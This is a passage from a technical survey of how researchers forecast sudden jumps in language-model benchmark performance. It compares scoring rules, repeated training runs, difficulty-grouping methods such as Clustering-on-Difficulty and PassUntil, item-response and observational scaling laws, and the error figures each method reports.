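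The 2024 study measured this loss of predictability in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the probability was rescaled to count only the listed options, that share fell to 40%. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore it, so even a continuous metric can be hard to predict.

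Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the effects of probability shifts between wrong options do not cancel out. A shift changes the score only if it moves a wrong option's probability above or below that of the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. They leave open whether this would work, because even when questions had the same probability on the correct option, their probabilities on the wrong options differed by orders of magnitude.

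### The case that some jumps are real

One objection to the scoring-rule explanation, made in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that people ultimately care about success on the whole task, and it is unclear whether a smoother metric can predict it. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run at all. The paper also warns of hindsight bias. Researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, but a forecast requires them to choose the metric beforehand.

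A smooth metric can also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) objects that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 7,342, the answers 7,343 and 2,342 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A model could get fewer digits wrong without getting much closer to being able to add.

Wei and colleagues had checked three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the jumps don't come from the choice of metric, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can also change abruptly. Both give credit for overlapping runs of words, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the per-token error rose only slightly.

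Their analysis of loss is more informative. On six emergent tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell even at sizes where its score was near chance, which looks like hidden progress. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which lowered both average losses. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. Much of the earlier improvement therefore reflected less overconfidence rather than better answers.

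The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same weakness. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it 90% probability scores about 1.31 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, a large improvement, even though it is no better at finding the correct answer. Part of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score could have come about this way.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared their results on twelve benchmarks. On eight, performance improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until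 the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved.

When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than the 0.75 of uniform guessing until the loss fell below the threshold. The choice of scoring rule is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern on those two exams. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually, so the graph bends there rather than jumping.

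Another developer's models could reach the same point at a loss other than 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The threshold could also come from something narrower than subject knowledge, such as learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues give some evidence against that explanation, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They think RACE improved earlier because it is easier, as it supplies the passage that contains the answer.

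### Evidence from repeated training runs

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

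As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size is most likely to see two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the skill appears at the third size, even though the chance of learning it rose smoothly across all four.

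Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its highest loss on any single token in an answer, a continuous counterpart of exact match. The two groups remained, so the scoring rule had not created them. The researchers found the same result when they reset some of the final layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some runs scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached that level consistently. The experiment therefore mainly shows a jump in the ability to follow a format rather than in knowledge.

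*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt changes within single training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models with many saved versions from each run. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random seed.

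The researchers also traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens influence its next prediction. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the jump came from a change inside the model.

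Abrupt learning of this kind is compatible with smooth scaling laws. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Each token's loss typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The total loss falls smoothly because the losses on different tokens drop at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose loss changed together and likewise found breakthroughs that were not visible in the overall loss.

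The studies differ on whether the timing is predictable. In three runs by Wang and colleagues, the loss on the same token dropped at almost the same point, but in the Pythia runs the timing depended heavily on the seed. The findings may both be right, since the Pythia models were smaller and the tasks were different. Neither finding comes from models near the current frontier, where training dozens of copies would cost too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that metrics explain some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real internal change.

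### Which jumps a finer metric reveals in advance

Whether a forecaster can see a jump coming depends on its cause.

| Cause of the jump | Is progress visible beforehand? | Possible forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of a long answer must be right | Yes, in per-token accuracy | Extend per-token accuracy, then convert it to full-answer accuracy |
| The test is too small to detect rare successes | Yes, with more questions or attempts | Extend the measured success rate |
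| Wrong options compete with the correct one | Partly | Forecast every option on every question (unproven) |
| Training runs succeed or fail by chance | Yes, across many runs, but not in a single run | Give a probability that the next run will succeed |
| Learning starts only below a certain loss | Not on the metrics tested | Once one model has crossed the threshold, apply it to others with the same training text and tokens |

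For long answers, the forecaster should check that the finer metric measures progress towards the task. A rise in per-token accuracy on arithmetic is more convincing if the numerical error is also shrinking. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option should rise relative to those of the wrong options, since it can rise without any gain in accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking subsets of a benchmark, because opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out in the average.

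If even a well-chosen metric stays flat as models grow, a forecaster cannot tell whether or when the ability will appear. GPT-3's results on Word in Context gave no indication that PaLM would succeed with about eight times the compute.

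## Predicting a jump from groups of questions of similar difficulty

A benchmark's overall score can stay flat while results on some of its questions are already changing. Several methods therefore split a benchmark into groups of questions of similar difficulty. The forecaster fits a curve to each group, extends it, and combines the extended curves into a forecast for the whole benchmark.

### What an average hides

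Gains on easy questions can swamp gains on hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, trained a series of small models and measured how often each one solved individual problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks. Two of the problems show the effect:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average of the two |
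|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 35.1% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.3% | 0.06% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 0.19% | 28.5% |
| 1.5 | 79.7% | 0.81% | 40.3% |

Between the last two models, the success rate on the harder problem more than quadrupled, but this contributed only 0.3 points to the average's rise of nearly 12. A curve fitted to the average therefore mostly describes the easier problem. Once a model solves the easier problem every time, any further gain must come from the harder one, and the curve contains almost no information about that problem.

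Opposite trends can also cancel out. If scores on half of the questions rise from 30% to 40% while scores on the other half fall from 20% to 10%, the average stays at 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI used difficulty groups to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Achiam and colleagues set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well the smaller models did on them. They then used the law

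-mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(-k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every problem in a group has a pass rate of 2%, so the left side is 3.9, and that each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by 40%. Three such increases take the pass rate to 10%, 24% and 43%. The pass rate seems to take off, but the fitted quantity shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

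The law only works for problems that every model in the fit has solved at least once, because zero has no logarithm. This is presumably why OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems.

OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and used only information from before training began, so it could not adjust the fit to the outcome. GPT-4 closely matched the prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one graphed in OpenAI's report. According to Achiam and colleagues, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. One possible reason is that the formula allows scores to approach 100%, so a few errors that persist at any scale would cause a shortfall.

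The forecast is good evidence that progress on problems small models occasionally solve is predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute. It provides no evidence about the 15 excluded problems (9% of the benchmark), where a jump from zero was most likely.

### Slice-and-Sandwich: opposite trends on easy and hard questions

OpenAI's law assumes that every group improves steadily with scale. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found otherwise on benchmarks where the overall score stays flat and then jumps. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better (a U), while performance on easy questions rose and then fell (an inverted U) before improving steadily. The two trends cancelled out at first, and the overall score jumped when performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

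A model can get worse at a hard question by becoming more confident in a tempting wrong answer. On a question with four options, uniform guessing has a Brier score of 0.75. A larger model that gives 70% to the tempting option and 10% to each of the others does worse, at 1.32. A still larger model that gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the others scores 0.12.

U-shaped scaling also appears elsewhere. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Zhao and colleagues recount that performance on most of the winning tasks followed a U shape once researchers tested still larger models, and Achiam and colleagues report that GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of them. Zhao and colleagues also produced a U in small models that learned to count. Average performance across many training runs dipped at medium sizes because fewer runs succeeded,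 while the successful runs kept improving. A U, like a jump, may therefore partly reflect which training runs happen to succeed.

Wu and Lo turned their finding into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Score every model on every question with a version of the Brier score.
2. Sort the questions by these scores and slice them into an easy group and a hard group.
3. Keep only the models below the compute threshold at which the overall score takes off. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group. The hard group gets a polynomial of degree 2, which can bend once and so can follow a U. The easy group gets one of degree 5, which can change direction up to four times and so can follow a rise, a dip and a second rise.
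4. Extend both curves past the threshold and combine them. The forecast for the whole benchmark lies between the two curves, like the filling in a sandwich.

Wu and Lo applied the method to MMLU, Persian-QA (a set of questions in Persian) and an arithmetic task. They consider it effective, but they show the forecasts only in graphs and report no error values, which makes the method's accuracy hard to compare with that of other methods. The method also suits only some benchmarks, since they found no U-shape on ARC or HellaSwag.

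The test was easier than a real forecast because Wu and Lo set the threshold by eye, after seeing where the jump occurred. They could use models right up to the jump, where performance on the easy questions may already have started to rise. A forecaster with only smaller models might see the dip and predict further decline. High-degree polynomials are also risky to extrapolate because the highest-power term soon dominates outside the range of the data. Wu and Lo's checks show that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of fit.

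Part of the pattern may come from the sorting. Suppose medium-sized models become more confident without learning more. Sorting by score then puts the questions they happen to get confidently right in the easy group and those they get confidently wrong in the hard group, so the two groups' trends separate and cancel out. Wu and Lo found that the U weakened but did not disappear when they used plain accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

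### Clustering-on-Difficulty: many groups and a mapping

Two groups may still mix very different questions. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) divides each benchmark into many small groups of similar questions, because a law for average loss gives the right accuracy only if the questions are about equally hard. If a model's loss on an answer is L, its chance of producing that answer is e^(-L). Two answers with losses of 0.1 and 4 have chances of 90% and 2%, an average of 46%, but their average loss of 2.05 corresponds to a chance of only 13%. With losses of 1.0 and 1.2, the two calculations give almost the same result, 33.5% and 33.3%.

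Their method, Clustering-on-Difficulty, works as follows:

1. Have eight small models answer each question 100 times. List the pass rates in order of model size. A question with the rates 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, becomes solvable at medium size. To reduce noise, Xu and colleagues also averaged each rate with those of the versions of the model saved just before and after.
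2. Remove questions that no small model ever solved, then group questions with similar lists. Each group must have at least ten questions, and questions too far from any group's centre stay out.
3. Fit each group's accuracy y to compute C with y = g + (1 - g)·e^(-aC^(-b) - c). Here g is the score from guessing, a and b control the growth, and c sets a ceiling.
4. Drop groups that do not support an extrapolation. Xu and colleagues required a > 1 and b > 0.1, which excludes groups that barely improve, and c between 0 and 1. When guessing scores zero, c = 1 means that accuracy can never exceed 37%.
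5. Extend the remaining curves to the target model's compute and average them, weighted by group size. This gives a forecast for the predictable subset, which is the part of the benchmark in the remaining groups.
6. Convert that forecast to a score on the whole benchmark. The conversion is a smooth curve that passes through 0% and 100% on both scales and follows the results of existing models.

The predictable subset contained 94% of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 77% of MATH (competition problems), but only 53% of BBH (hard BIG-Bench tasks).

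Xu and colleagues used models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters to predict the results of a 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 27 times as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter one. Besides these three benchmarks, they used GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), MBPP (programming), DROP (reading) and AGIEval (human exams). The errors below are in percentage points.

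| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loss, then convert it to a score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Power law with several joined segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Law fitted to pass rates, as for GPT-4 | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Exponential law fitted to the whole benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Grouping alone, without the mapping | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Full method, without an outside model | 2.65 | 4.98 |
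| Full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The full method's lead depends heavily on Qwen2-72B, a public model about as large as the target, whose results Xu and colleagues included when fitting the conversion curve in step 6. Without those results, the average error rises to 2.65 points, slightly worse than with grouping alone. Qwen2-72B's scores were also close to the target's (88.63% against 88.55% on GSM8K, for example). Using its eight scores as the forecast would have given an average error of about 2.6 points, better than any of the four rival methods. Nobody could have been sure of such a close match in advance, but it shows that these benchmarks were not very hard to forecast once a comparable model existed.

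Accuracy can sometimes be predicted without splitting a benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy on whole benchmarks directly to compute and predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error below 3 points. But the larger models used at most 6.7 times the compute of the models in the fit, and the paper excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Its method therefore forecasts growth after accuracy has risen above chance, whereas the grouping methods are meant to find a signal before that.

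### PassUntil: sampling until a rare success

A question can look unsolved because the researcher gave the model too few attempts. Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil to measure very low success rates. The model keeps answering a question until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. If the model doesn't reach r successes, it stops after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

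Stopping at the first success and estimating the success rate as 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, gives an estimate that is too high on average. For a question with a true success rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%. The relative error is larger for rarer successes, so this bias can also make progress from a very low base look slower than it is.

Hu and colleagues fitted nearly the same law as OpenAI, but with model size in place of compute. They used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict one with 2.4 billion, first with one curve per benchmark and then with one per question. For questions with too few successes to fit, they predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a success rate using the relation they had found on easier questions. The two HumanEval rows below come from two series of models with different training data.

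| Benchmark | Actual success rate | One curve for the benchmark | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code-trained series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Separate curves gave better predictions than a single curve in three of the four cases. In the first, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The exception was Emoji Movie, where the model must name a film from a row of emojis; the separate curves were off by 19% and the single curve by 9%. The extrapolations were short, since the target model had only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

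The law can fail even when rare successes are observed. On five of eight tasks in which models had to learn unusual patterns from a few examples, success rates grew faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a task. The one that works best in small models may improve slowly, while another improves faster and eventually overtakes it. A curve fitted before that point would predict too little progress. A two-part curve based on this idea fit the results more closely, but Hu and colleagues describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

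PassUntil also works only where guessing cannot succeed. On a four-option test, a model with no relevant ability still passes a quarter of the time by guessing, which hides rare real successes. The number of attempts needed also rises quickly as success becomes rarer. Reliably detecting a success rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts.

### A group with no successes has no slope

On the other three tasks with unusual patterns, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Zero successes set an upper limit on the success rate but don't show how fast it is growing. Suppose three models of increasing size each make 1,000 attempts at a group of questions and always fail. Their true success rates could be 0.0001%, 0.001% and 0.01%, in which case three more steps of the same kind would bring the rate to 10%. They could also be 0.01% for all three, with no progress.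 In both cases, the models would most likely fail every attempt.

OpenAI avoided this by leaving out the hardest problems. Clustering-on-Difficulty removes unsolved questions from its groups, and its conversion curve then relies on those questions relating to the rest of the benchmark as they did for earlier models. If no small model has solved any question, the method has no predictable subset to work from. Wu and Lo's Brier score can always be calculated, but it can change because of a model's confidence alone.

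Another solution is to make the questions easier by a controlled amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models hints of varying strength, such as the opening part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words masked. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even in models that scored near zero without one.

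The forecast assumes that a given hint always helps as much as a fixed multiple of compute. If a hint helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, and a model scores 20% with that hint, then a successor with a hundred times the compute should score 20% without the hint. The researchers fit one S-shaped surface to all the results, with and without hints, and then set the hint to zero to forecast scores without hints.

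They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP. Using the stronger-model hints and only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, while a standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard fit was a weak baseline, though, because scores near zero barely constrain it. For one family, it predicted almost 100% when the true score was 12%.

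Hints require verified worked solutions, and the forecasts also depend on repeated training runs. With the stronger-model hints on Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over all available runs, but 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level of compute. Their main results exclude benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, so they give little evidence of how often the method would predict a success that never happens.

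### Choosing the groups after seeing the results

When a forecaster can choose the groups, the filters and the formula, some combination may fit a known result by luck. Clustering-on-Difficulty involves many such choices. Without its filters, the average error on the 70-billion-parameter model rises from 1.55 to 2.61 points. Two other ways of forming groups give errors of 2.51 and 2.82. Leaving the guessing term out of the formula raises the error on BBH from 0.47 to 11.65 points. Xu and colleagues compared all of these variants on the same target model, so the error of the best one is probably lower than the error of a new forecast would be.

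Xu and colleagues also applied the groups to a second target model with a different architecture. The average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for the exponential law, but the largest error was slightly worse, at 8.11 compared with 7.86. They suggest that the groups work better when the small models resemble the target. The lead over the exponential law could also be smaller than it was for the first target because some of the original choices happened to suit that target.

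In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe the list used to group each question as having nine pass rates, although there were only eight small models. They don't explain the difference. They state that they did not use the target's results, so the number may be a mistake. If the ninth rate did come from the target, the groups would already contain some information about the results being predicted.

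Forecasters can avoid fits that look better than they are by using one set of attempts to form the groups and another to fit the curves. They can also make every choice using one target model and test the method on another, or register the forecast before the result exists, as OpenAI did.

Differences between groups are easy to misread, even when the groups are defined by an outside measure such as human working time. In METR's data, the group on which models improve fastest seems to have shifted towards harder tasks since reasoning models appeared. *CurveShift* (2026) compared this pattern with a simulation that gave each model a single ability score. In both the simulation and the real data, models improved fastest on tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes. The fit was worse elsewhere. For example, on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, real success rates rose by 17 percentage points a year and simulated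 ones by 31. The simulation still reproduced most of the apparent shift, so groups that improve at different speeds do not necessarily need separate laws.

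## Fitting one scale of model ability and task difficulty

Fitting a separate curve to each group of questions takes a lot of data, and each curve applies only to its own group. A forecaster can instead place every model and question on one scale. A single relation then connects compute to ability, and a model's chance of success on a question can be calculated from the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

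### From compute to loss to accuracy

The main alternative is the two-step route through loss that Bhagia and colleagues use. Their task loss is a model's loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. With N for model size and D for the amount of training text, the two steps are:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(-k(L - M)))

E is the lowest possible loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and M is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The constant k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. In total, each benchmark has nine constants.

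To fit the equations, the researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, combining four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) with four amounts of training text (20 to 200 tokens per parameter). Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models combined. For the second equation, they also used versions saved during training, which gave about 1,400 data points, and added an artificial point where zero loss means 100% accuracy.

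The forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The table shows where the errors for the smaller target arose, as percentages of the true values.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error of the full forecast |
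|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was poor, but this did not spoil the accuracy forecast. On ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the predicted accuracy was far too low.

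Bhagia and colleagues recommend checking beforehand how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates across the last ten saved versions of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. But their figures imply a correlation of only about 0.3 with the error of the full forecast, so the check gives limited warning of a poor forecast.

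The ladder also avoids sudden jumps in performance because it takes a model's answer to be the option text with the lowest loss. Even small models make measurable progress in this format. When models must instead choose a letter from a list, they show no measurable progress until they have several billion parameters, which makes a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion much harder to extrapolate from.

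### From compute to ability to success

Item Response Scaling Laws, the method of Truong and colleagues, puts ability in the place of loss:

θ = a·log C + b

score = average over all questions of 1/(1 + e^(-d(θ - z)))

The constants a and b are specific to one family of models. Each task has its own discrimination d and difficulty z, which are the same for every model. Suppose again that a family has ability 0 at 10^22 FLOP and gains 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. If a benchmark consists of three tasks with difficulties -1, 1 and 3 and discrimination 1, the family's expected score is 35% at 10^22 FLOP, 58% at 10^23 and 79% at 10^24. To add a fourth task, the forecaster needs only its difficulty and discrimination, whereas forecasting through loss requires a new fit when the benchmark changes.

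The data come from a controlled experiment that trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 mixes of training text and saved them at several points in training. All 6,612 saved versions answered the same 37,682 multiple-choice questions, giving about 249 million results. The method summarises these results in about 141,000 numbers: one ability per version on each of the ten benchmarks, and two parameters per question. Truong and colleagues estimated the question parameters from five of the mixes, then used them to estimate abilities for the other 20.

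### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong answers

A record of right and wrong answers misses progress on questions that a model still gets wrong. Truong and colleagues therefore fit the probability of the correct answer, P. They treat it as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The mean of the distribution is p, the chance of success according to the IRT formula, and the precision φ sets how closely the observed values should cluster around p:

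Beta loss = -Σ log f(P; p, φ)

Here f is the density of the Beta distribution, and the sum is over every pair of model and question. Fitting means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimize this loss.

The probability of the correct answer carries far more information than a right-or-wrong result. In a simulation of the Rasch model with 100 questions, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost exactly, whereas right-or-wrong results required at least 64 test-takers. Real data will show a smaller advantage, because the simulated probabilities followed the IRT formula with very little noise. The probability of the correct answer can also rise without a gain in accuracy.

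### Fifty questions per benchmark

Once the questions' difficulties are known, a new model has to answer only a few of them. The procedure estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, picks the question that would reveal the most about it, and repeats. Good choices have high discrimination and a difficulty near the current ability estimate, since a question the model will almost certainly pass or fail adds little information.

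Truong and colleagues stopped after 50 questions per benchmark. They call this a 99.9% reduction, but 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks is 500 out of 37,682, a 98.7% reduction.

They tested how well the method predicts which mix of training text will produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. They fitted the line from compute to ability on smaller models, extended it to 1 billion parameters, and counted how often the resulting predictions ranked two mixes correctly. On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, the method did as well as predicting through loss when that approach also used probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it produced no reliable trend.

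Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to questions that are too alike. The standard deviation of question difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, so BoolQ has few questions suited to models of unusually low or high ability.

The failure on HellaSwag is surprising because the ladder predicted that benchmark very well. One possible reason is that a ladder forecast succeeds if it comes within a point or two of the true score, but two mixes of training text may differ by less than that. A method can also rank every mix correctly and still predict scores that are all too high, so the ranking test is weak evidence about when a model will reach a particular score.

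### Transfer from easy questions to hard ones

Truong and colleagues also tested whether ability measured on easy questions predicts success on hard ones. They split each benchmark into an easy part and a hard part, based on the average probability that models gave to the correct answers. They then estimated each model's ability from the easy part alone and used it to predict the curve for the hard part. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. The same approach worked from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge, two sets of science questions. The models' abilities on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

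The experiment shows that researchers can skip known hard questions when they evaluate another model. The difficulty estimates for those questions came from models in the five calibration mixes, including models as large as those in the test. A forecaster needs to tell from small models' failures how hard a question will be for a larger one, and the experiment does not show that this is possible.

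The scale can also improve predictions of success over repeated attempts. If a model solves a question with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^k. When p is 1%, all of the first 50 attempts will fail about 60% of the time. Using the observed success rate as p then predicts zero chance of success for any number of attempts. The IRT formula gives a value above zero because it also uses the model's results on other questions and other models' results on this one.

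In a test with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts per question, the IRT estimates were more accurate for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. Truong and colleagues consider this result preliminary because the test was small. They had also removed questions with extremely low success rates.

They name two limits besides the need for difficulty estimates from earlier models. Difficulties may not carry over to a different test setup, as on ARC-AGI-3. And where predicting performance from loss already works well, as on MMLU, calibrating every question may not be worth the effort.

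### Observational scaling laws

The methods above rely on models trained under controlled conditions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used public models from many developers. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a single curve from compute to scores fits these models poorly. Ruan and colleagues assumed that model families differ only in this efficiency, and that a given level of ability leads to the same results in every family.

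They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. The three together accounted for about 97%.

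Ability in this method, S, is therefore a list of three numbers. Two equations connect it to compute and to the score Y on a harder task:

S = u·log C + v

log(Y/(1 - Y)) = β·S + α

The constants u and v differ between families, while β and α are the same across families. For each family, the equations combine into an S-shaped curve of Y against the logarithm of compute. In the families with known training compute, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues give ability a meaningful unit by expressing it as the compute a Meta Llama 2 model would need to reach the same level.

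For their main test, they fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the results of 30 models above that limit. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. On these, S predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models below it scored near 100%.

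Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that the predictions held up. In a separate test, they accurately predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps.

However, these tests predict existing models' scores on harder tasks from their scores on easier ones. Calculating GPT-4's score as an agent requires its scores on ordinary benchmarks. To forecast an untrained model, a developer must first estimate its ability by extending the line that relates compute to ability in its model family, which adds an error that these tests don't measure. The tests do show that ordinary benchmarks can reveal where a steep rise will come, even when the models in the fit score only slightly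 above chance.

### Separating size from ability

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general ability extracted from benchmark scores may largely reflect size. Kearns (2025) makes this objection to observational scaling laws in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in 2026. Kearns also objects that principal component analysis has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of question wording, so these errors can end up in the ability estimates.

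Kearns's structured capabilities model combines scaling laws with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to infer abilities from test results:

ability = w·log N + residual

transformed score = Σ (loading × ability) + error

N is the number of parameters, and w sets how strongly size affects each ability. A loading sets how strongly an ability affects a task. The transformed score is the log-odds of success after a correction for guessing. Because the statistical model uses size and not compute, it treats two language models with the same number of parameters alike, even if one trained on ten times as much text.

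Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks. An ordinary factor analysis had found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation. The structured model found three large factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The third mattered most for tasks that require keeping track of several steps, and it was mostly present in the largest models.

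Transforming the scores explains most of the change, because analysing the transformed scores without including size gives almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns, however, argues that including size shows that the single general factor was an illusion.

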